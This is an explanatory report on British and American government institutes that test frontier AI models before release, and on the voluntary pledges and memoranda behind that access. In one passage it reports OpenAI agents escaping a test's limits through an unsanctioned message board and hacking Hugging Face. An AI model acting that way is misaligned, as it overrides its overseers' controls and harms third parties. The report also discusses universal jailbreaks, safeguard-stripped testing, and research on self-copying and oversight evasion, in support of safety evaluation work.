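# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and legislative oversight of the voluntary commitments behind it

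## The institutes and what they test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since November 2023, the British government has had an institute that tests some of these models before public release. The United States has a counterpart inside its national measurement agency. Developers mostly give both bodies access because they promised to or see some benefit in it, not because a statute requires it.

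### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer adjusts them over weeks or months of computation, first so that the model predicts text and other data, then so that it follows instructions, solves problems and carries out long tasks with software tools. The developer also trains the model to refuse some requests, and usually adds filters meant to detect misuse. The model can behave very differently with the filters than without them. Testers prefer to remove the refusals when they measure what a model is able to do, but need them left in to measure what a member of the public could get out of it.

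A developer's employees usually get a new model first. They use it to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, help build its successor. This stage, called internal deployment, can begin long before release, so a check just before release does little about accidents that happen earlier. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, described one such accident in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

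Release means making the model available outside the company, either to everyone or, in a limited release, to selected customers. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can restrict or withdraw a model if problems emerge. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download and cannot take them back. Testing before release is commonly called "pre-deployment testing", which is a little misleading because the developer's own staff may have been using the model for weeks before an institute gets it.

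Testing a model before release is useful to a government mainly because it gives people time to prepare. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Early warning of such an ability can let hospitals and power stations patch their software before attackers can use the model. Tests of closed models also help predict what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The institute compared the two on cyber tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A cyber result on a closed model is therefore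 a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download within the year and run without any company being able to switch it off.

Governments also test models because companies have a commercial motive to grade their own products leniently, and because governments know things about weapons and hostile states that companies cannot easily find out. Officials worry about falling behind, too. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, then the British institute's chief technology officer, said the thing that kept her up at night was the speed of the technology relative to that of the governments that have to respond to it.

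### The British institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three companies it now tests: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak told The Star that they described AI's abilities as accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". That November he announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

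Until July 2026 AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which made it part of the ministry rather than a separate agency. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up DSIT. Responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. Four months later the footer of AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, sits in both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department.

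AISI's leadership changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had been interim director. By 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) was addressing Henry de Zoete as director, and at the end of November de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed a public letter to Burnham as AISI's directors. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

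The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. DSIT (2026), in a memorandum to Parliament on its spending plans, put AISI's research and development budget at £60 million for 2026–27, £9 million (13%) less than the year before. The two figures probably differ because the memorandum counts only research and development. In spring 2026 the research budget was falling, as the government's multi-year spending settlement had set out, but ministers reversed course in the autumn. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of AI measures ahead of the October Budget, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that it included an additional £120 million for AISI. The effect depends on the period the money covers. It would nearly triple AISI's annual funding if spent in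 one year, but increase it by a little under half if spread over four.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) stated that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

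Some of the institutes' tests concern misuse by humans. They measure how much a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or do dangerous chemistry and biology, and how well the developer's safeguards withstand a determined attempt to get round them. The findings on safeguards are mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests. According to CIR Magazine's summary, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. They later needed longer, but still found a way past the protections of every system they tried.

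The other part concerns what a model might do without anyone asking. AISI studies whether models behave as their developers intend, whether people can keep control of a model that is somewhat misaligned, and whether a model could conduct AI research, copy itself or manipulate people to evade oversight. It also studies how AI might sway people's opinions. These questions are harder to settle than whether a model can break into a server, partly because the worrying behaviour may not appear in a test.

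### The American centre

The American body sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department responsible for measurement science and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would stay where it was. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Friesen (2024), in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer revised after the order, cites it as the reason for updating NASA's own vocabulary. The centre's job seems to have changed much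 less than its name. Its mandate opens with almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.

Under that mandate, CAISI is the federal government's main contact for companies that want their systems tested. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It collaborates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on other work. The examples of risks do not include loss of control over AI, which takes up much of AISI's research agenda, though the list is not exhaustive. NIST's page on the centre lists no director, budget or headcount, so CAISI's size is hard to compare with AISI's.

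Two of CAISI's tasks have no real British equivalent. It represents American interests abroad against what its mandate describes as burdensome and unnecessary regulation by foreign governments. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems, including for possible hidden backdoors. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and then GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without the developers' permission. The voluntary arrangements matter for models whose weights stay private, and for any model before its release. The American and British institutes have sometimes worked together on testing these models, and NIST lists joint tests dating back to when both institutes still had "safety" in their names.

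### Tester, adviser, standards body, regulator

Both government institutes test AI models, but neither has the power of a medicines regulator, whose approval a drug needs before it can go on sale.

A tester can report that a model completed a particular simulated cyberattack, or that its safeguards failed after a certain number of hours of effort. These findings are not binding, and someone else has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

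AISI advises developers and ministers, who make the decisions. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026, Narayan said that the institute collaborates with developers to measure capabilities and "recommend risk mitigations", which developers may decline (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The clearest example of its advice to ministers is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote, with considerable stated uncertainty, that if development continued as it was, AI might gain abilities faster than people learned to supervise and restrain it. They added that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, because companies were using AI to build their next models. The letter did not oblige any company to act, but it plainly influenced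 Burnham, who read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day and said that he wanted an agreement among the G20 countries (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

NIST has traditionally set standards for how things should be done, so that different people's results can be compared. In November 2026, CAISI released draft guidance for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone with a task beyond what they could do without it, and two laboratories that measure it differently can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. NIST's standards in this field are voluntary. AISI does some of this work less formally through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes have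 adopted. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to go further and help set the requirements that private testing firms must meet, though they accept that ministers would first have to widen its remit.

A regulator makes or enforces rules that companies must obey, and can punish them if they don't. The European Union's regulator for frontier models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models, and the Act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. The AI Office may run tests too, but a developer that refused it access would risk a penalty.

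The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Officials from its member governments first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Network members compare methods and publish shared practices, but membership gives them no power over developers.

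AISI tests models, gives advice and does some work on standards. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, before or after release, and it cannot stop a release because of what it finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think the institute has been highly effective, say that it relies on the goodwill of the frontier companies and that only legislation could change that.

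## What developers promised

AISI depends on the goodwill of developers, who made a few public pledges, nearly all between June 2023 and May 2024. In the published texts, the companies promised much less than letting governments test new models before release, though ministers, MPs and journalists have often described the pledges that way.

The earliest pledge became public in June 2023, when Sunak announced at London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the three chief executives had each agreed to pre-release access when they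 met Sunak in May. Officials then negotiated the wording of the announcement with the companies, but not the technical details. Because the announcement said "or", a company could keep the promise as worded without giving early access, for example by letting officials use a model more freely than ordinary customers from the day of release.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

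The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The closest to government testing is "internal and external red-teaming", which means attacking a model, or trying to get dangerous help from it, to find its weaknesses. The companies promised to do this for "all major public releases" of new models within scope. They would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias. They would also use "independent domain experts", which a company could do by hiring a few biologists on contract. The clause does not mention government testers, which is understandable because neither the British nor the American institute existed yet.

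In the next commitment, companies promised to "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The specific duty is to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Companies would "engage closely with governments" in that work, "as appropriate". A company can share its own test findings with a government without giving officials access to the model.

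The companies also agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial testing. They could omit findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The text sets no deadline for a report, so it is unclear whether a company may release a model before publishing its report.

The document is a little clearer about when testing should happen. The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and includes external testing in that duty. The numbered commitments do not repeat the word "before". According to Slaughter and May's summary, the administration's fact sheet presented the promise as internal and external testing before release. That is a fair reading of the whole document, but the promise still lets the company choose who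 does the testing.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so nothing in the text ended them when Joe Biden left office. But the commitments apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", of which the text's examples include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every major model released since then. If it means the day a model is released, they would not cover a very capable model that was slightly less powerful than a competitor's. The first reading seems more natural because the text names models of the time, but a company's lawyers could defend the second.

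### The Bletchley statement

Most of the confusion about what developers promised goes back to 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a "chair's statement", in which the host records the outcome of a session. It names ten governments, the European Union and ten company participants: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

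According to the statement, participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" themselves. Governments recognise "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their countries. These evaluations should happen before and after deployment.

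That last point is the closest any of the joint texts comes to government testing before release, but it concerns what governments should do, and no sentence obliges a company to hand over a model. Governments need only see that external evaluations happen, which they could do by encouraging companies to hire private testers. The statement gives AISI a first milestone, to have its testing process ready for the models due out in 2024, but gives the companies no equivalent. The companies share only in a closing "ambition" to work together on putting the outcomes into practice.

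The prime minister described a firmer commitment in his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023). He announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models before release, and he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had to their models. The chair's statement has no provision about access. The companies may have given Sunak private assurances, and TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting suggests that the chief executives of three of them had done so in May. That would not be the same as a public undertaking by ten companies in November.

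In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak calls the result a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. The release's own summary is more careful. It says the parties agreed that governments have a role in seeing that external testing occurs. In their statements for the release, Hassabis was excited about the new institute and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither said that his company would supply a model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the same release that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

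Much of the coverage echoed the speech. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) presented the outcome as a commitment in its headline, though the article called the agreement non-binding. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) used the verb "vet", which implies a power to reject. Even a law firm, Pinsent Masons, wrote in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* that government officials would examine the leading companies' models. Other reporters noticed the gaps. UKTN, in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), could not establish whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, pointed out that Sunak had not explained how, if at all, the agreement differed from the June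 promise.

Within months, the firmer version had become the accepted one in Parliament. In a May 2024 statement carried by Wired-Gov, Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, said that Bletchley had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to AISI. Rowe's *MPs on AI*, which reported on the committee's work, described developers that refused access as acting "in contravention of the agreement". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said more specifically that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. The summit chair's statement supports none of these accounts, so an MP who accused a company of breaking the agreement would struggle to cite the commitment it had broken.

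### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, are the most detailed of the pledges. Sixteen organisations signed at first, nine of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

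Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, signatories must assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below them. By the next summit, in France in February 2025, they also had to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, listed twelve companies with published policies, compared with twenty signatories.

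The clauses about outsiders are much softer, in large part because of the phrase "as appropriate", which occurs four times in the numbered clauses. Companies promise to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", though the assessment before deployment has no such qualification. The same qualification applies to their promises to consider the results of outside evaluations, to take advice from their home governments on thresholds, and to share confidential information with trusted bodies. The company alone decides what is appropriate. The phrase has legitimate uses, since a small company with a modest model may have no reason to call in a national laboratory. But it also means that a critic must dispute the company's judgement and cannot simply point to a missed step.

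In disputes over government testing, critics most often bring up the first clause, on risk assessment. Under it, companies "should also consider results" from internal and external evaluations. Its examples of external evaluators are independent third parties, home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The clause asks companies to consider existing results, but does not require them to commission an outside test or give a tester access. The listed evaluators need not all take part, because the clause introduces them with "such as".

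Short quotations can make this clause look stronger than it is. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a campaign document about the 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, quotes the part about external evaluations but omits the examples, including the reference to home governments. It does keep the qualifier "as appropriate", and it accuses Google only of violating the spirit of this clause. Its firmer accusation concerns the last of the eight clauses.

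Under that clause, signatories must explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in assessing their models, their safety frameworks and whether they follow those frameworks. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve nobody, so a developer could write that no government had tested its model and comply in full. A developer that says nothing would find it harder to claim compliance, because the clause requires an explanation. Readers can check whether that explanation exists, which makes this the easiest of the outside-involvement clauses to enforce by public pressure. But the clause sets no date and does not say whether the company owes an explanation for every model or only a general account of its practice.

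Another clause requires "public transparency" on how companies carry out the other commitments, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, such as a working recipe for a jailbreak. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company itself makes this judgment, although it knows its own commercial loss far better than the public's gain. To partly offset these exceptions, companies "should still share" more detailed information with trusted actors, including home governments, but again only "as appropriate". The clause leaves open which facts should be public and which should go only to trusted bodies, a question Belfield (2025) takes up in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. Even a generous answer would entitle a government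 only to information, not to the use of a model.

The text also leaves "deploying" undefined, so a company that counts internal use as deployment must assess the risks much earlier than one that counts only release. Companies may change how they meet the commitments as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, praised this flexibility in the UK government's press release on the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

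Ministers described the Seoul commitments more accurately than they had described Bletchley. The press release focuses on safety frameworks and thresholds, and it repeats the phrase "home governments as appropriate". Sunak claimed the commitments would "ensure" transparency and accountability, which was optimistic for a voluntary text. The Korean minister, Lee Jong Ho, said he hoped companies would build cooperative networks with the AI safety institutes "in the future", which suggests the companies had not already promised the institutes their models. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, wrote in the same release that regulation would obviously have to accompany the pledge.

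### Which government is "home"?

The Seoul text defines an organisation's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are American, so their home government is that of the United States. AISI could still test their models as an independent evaluator, or as a body that the American government considers appropriate, but the text gives Britain no standing of its own with these companies.

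Google DeepMind is the difficult case because it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The answer depends on which organisation signed, and the official documents differ on this. The copy of the commitments in AGORA lists "Google", while the government's press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single signatory. Tom Lue, who spoke for the company in that release, was an executive at Google DeepMind.

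The home government is American if the signatory is Google, or British if Google DeepMind is treated as an organisation in its own right. The first reading is probably better, because the commitments name Google, and the home country of a subsidiary acting under its parent's authority is usually determined by the parent's headquarters. The second is also plausible, because Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models and the British government evidently thought its name worth adding.

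The Bletchley statement names Google and Google DeepMind separately and gives the testing role to governments for models "developed within their countries". Google DeepMind has researchers in both Britain and the United States, so each country could claim a role in testing the same model. The statement also preserves the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed, which includes nearly every government. Six months later, at Seoul, a rule based on where each company is headquartered reduced the governments involved to one per company.

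The difference mattered a lot to Britain. It co-hosted the Seoul summit and had the best-established testing institute, yet none of the twenty signatories has its headquarters there unless Google DeepMind counts. On the stricter reading, Britain is not the home government of any signatory to the commitments it helped to secure.

In practice, companies have not treated the headquarters rule as a limit. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States that it allowed to judge the model's safety. The Seoul text did not oblige Anthropic to do that. Olson's *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (2026) notes that Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give American officials early access to new models. Alphabet's agreement fits the view that Google's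 home government is in Washington, but a company can make separate agreements with as many governments as it likes.

### After Seoul

Later summits did not fill the gap. The Paris summit of February 2025 was the deadline for the Seoul frameworks, and the four late signatures were added there, but developers seem to have made no new promise about government testing.

The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 produced a new pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as two voluntary commitments endorsed by leading frontier companies and Indian firms. One is to study how people use AI, so that governments have evidence for policy on matters such as jobs. The other concerns multilingual and contextual evaluations, according to PTI's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier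 AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). These would presumably show whether a model works as well in Hindi or Tamil as it does in English. Such evaluations are useful, but they have little to do with whether officials see a dangerous model before the public does. Perrigo (2026) recalled that governments first designed the summits to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI, but the developers' joint pledge at this fourth summit was about other things.

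The Seoul commitments therefore remain the main joint text that anyone can use to hold a developer to account over outside testing. The table lists them alongside the three earlier pledges.

| Pledge | Duty on developers | Timing | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing Street promise, June 2023 (three companies) | Give Britain "early or priority access" to models | None stated | Priority access need not be early |
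| White House commitments, July 2023 (seven companies, later joined by eight) | Test models internally and externally; publish reports; work toward sharing information | Testing before release, according to the introduction; no deadline for reports | The company chooses the outside testers |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 (ten company participants) | Conduct safety testing; collaborate with governments | Before and after deployment | No duty to give a government any model |
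| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (sixteen companies, later twenty) | Assess risks; publish a safety framework; explain any outside involvement | Assessment before deployment; framework by February 2025; no date for the explanation | Outside results count "as appropriate", and involvement may be nil |

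## How access is agreed and what it includes

The public pledges contain almost no practical detail, so each institute has to agree access with each company separately. The usual result is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two parties intend to do but generally isn't enforceable in court. The British government has published three of these in full. Outsiders know about the American ones, and about AISI's own testing arrangements with developers, only from announcements and press reports. AISI's arrangements probably matter more than the three published texts.

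### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British partner. The announcement does not define "major", which leaves room for argument when a company presents a new model as a modest update to an old one.

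The Trump administration kept these agreements but changed them. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also said it had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships as "ongoing" under "updated MOUs".

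Neither source lists the changes, but the stated purpose is clearly different. In 2024 the institute wanted to study and reduce safety risks, and it linked the work to Biden's executive order on AI and the White House commitments. In 2026 CAISI wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition", and left out its British partner.

The 2026 announcement gives more detail about how testing works. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, so a company that signs with CAISI is also opening its models to officials outside CAISI. These evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. By the time of the announcement, CAISI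 had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier lab now took part. That depends on which labs count as major, because the five companies taking part did not include Meta or Amazon, which had both signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

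It has since become harder to tell which officials a developer is dealing with. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff were answering informally to a White House office. A company willing to show an unreleased model to measurement scientists might reasonably be less willing if political staff could see the results.

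### The British agreements

Ministers negotiate broad partnerships with AI companies, and access for AISI is usually a small part of them. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Amodei signed the earliest of the published texts, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of it concerns AI in public services, science and the economy. Its only provision on AISI is that the two sides will continue their research on capabilities and security risks.

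DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has a little more on testing, all of it tentative. Cooperation "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum does not set out the terms of that partnership, so it is unclear what would be expanded.

The most specific text is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kendall and Hassabis signed. It promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and runs for 36 months. As with the Downing Street promise of 2023, "priority" does not necessarily mean early. The memorandum also bears on which government is "home" to Google DeepMind, because the legal party is Google LLC, at its California address, and "Google DeepMind"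 is the short name for it.

On the day DSIT published this memorandum, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second one, on research. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, said the research memorandum covered joint publications and access to proprietary models, data and ideas. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it similarly, and neither reproduces its text. Isaac and Larter also wrote that the company had worked with AISI on testing since November 2023, so the two sides must have had some earlier arrangement, formal or informal, which they have not described.

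Microsoft signed with both governments in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes planned work with CAISI on shared datasets and methods for probing unexpected behaviour. Its work with AISI would cover high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts.

| Agreement | What is public | Access described | Duration |
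|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024, later renegotiated | Announcements | "Major new models" before and after release (2024 terms) | Not stated |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Announcements | Evaluation before and after release | Not stated |
| DSIT with Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text | None | Not stated |
| DSIT with OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | None | Not stated |
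| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text | "Priority technical access" for AISI | 36 months |
| AISI with Google DeepMind on research, December 2025 | Announcements | Proprietary models, data and ideas | Not stated |
| AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | Announcement | Joint testing of Microsoft's models | Not stated |

### What the public terms leave open

None of these documents specifies how many days before release a tester must have the model, which may be the most important omission. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks. The 2024 American wording requires only that access come before release, so two days with a model would satisfy it.

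A notice period matters less when testers work with a company continuously. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration on biological misuse that began in May 2025 and continued through two product releases, with meetings about once a week. AISI tested prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again. Testers who already know a company's systems can presumably do more in a few days than newcomers can. But this work focused on safeguards, and familiarity with earlier filters is less useful for measuring what a new model can do.

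The public terms also give little detail on confidentiality and publication. They do not settle whether an institute may publish a finding the company dislikes, or whether the company may edit the report first. Ministers have declined to tell MPs which models developers shared, so officials evidently treat even the existence of some tests as confidential.

The security terms in the Google DeepMind memorandum cover only the handling of data, mostly personal data. A proper access contract would need much more. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that testers agree to destroy data after testing and not to log a model's answers in a way that would help someone copy the model. It also recommends that access expire on a set date, that testers tell the developer about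 any dangerous capability within a set number of hours of discovering it, and that the developer waive legal claims against people who test in good faith. None of these terms are in the published memoranda. They may well be in the unpublished agreements, since a company would probably not hand over an unprotected model without similar terms.

### Levels of access

Access can range from a chat window to a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues sort it into three levels: black-box access with minimal information, grey-box access with a partial view of the internals, and white-box access to everything. Hurel and colleagues use the same levels in their Access–Risk Matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to various security risks. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker but isn't the main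 mechanism, and "low" means it contributes indirectly.

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, and present them as indicative. Google supported the project. The project also covers private evaluators and independent researchers, so it applies to AISI and CAISI only by analogy. A government institute probably has better security than a small testing firm, but it is a more attractive target for foreign spies. The table gives the ratings for three types of access, and a dash means the matrix has no rating.

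| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Copying its abilities from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
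| Stolen log-in details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its authorisation | Medium | – | High |

Plain queries get a higher rating than access to internals for getting past safeguards because an attacker needs only queries to do it. A tester who can read the internals can nearly always send queries too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines the levels as cumulative in this way. A developer should therefore add the columns together when deciding how much access to give.

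Black-box access gives a tester roughly what a customer has. That is enough to learn what ordinary users could get from a model and whether its refusals hold up under attack. It provides much weaker evidence that a model cannot do something, because testers can try only a limited number of prompts and their assumptions shape which ones they try. Brundage and colleagues want testers to be able to adjust how much reasoning the model does, since a model that stops reasoning early may look less capable than it is.

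The developer's main worry at this level is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a copy. A government tester is unlikely to do this, but anyone who stole the tester's password could. Testers also discover jailbreaks, and a leaked list of working jailbreaks would be useful to criminals.

Testing a version of a model with reduced safeguards gives much better evidence of what the model can do. If testers have only the safeguarded version, a low score on a biology test may mean only that the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version, then adapt it to versions with more protections. OpenAI switched off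 individual protections so that AISI could examine one layer at a time, and suspended the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

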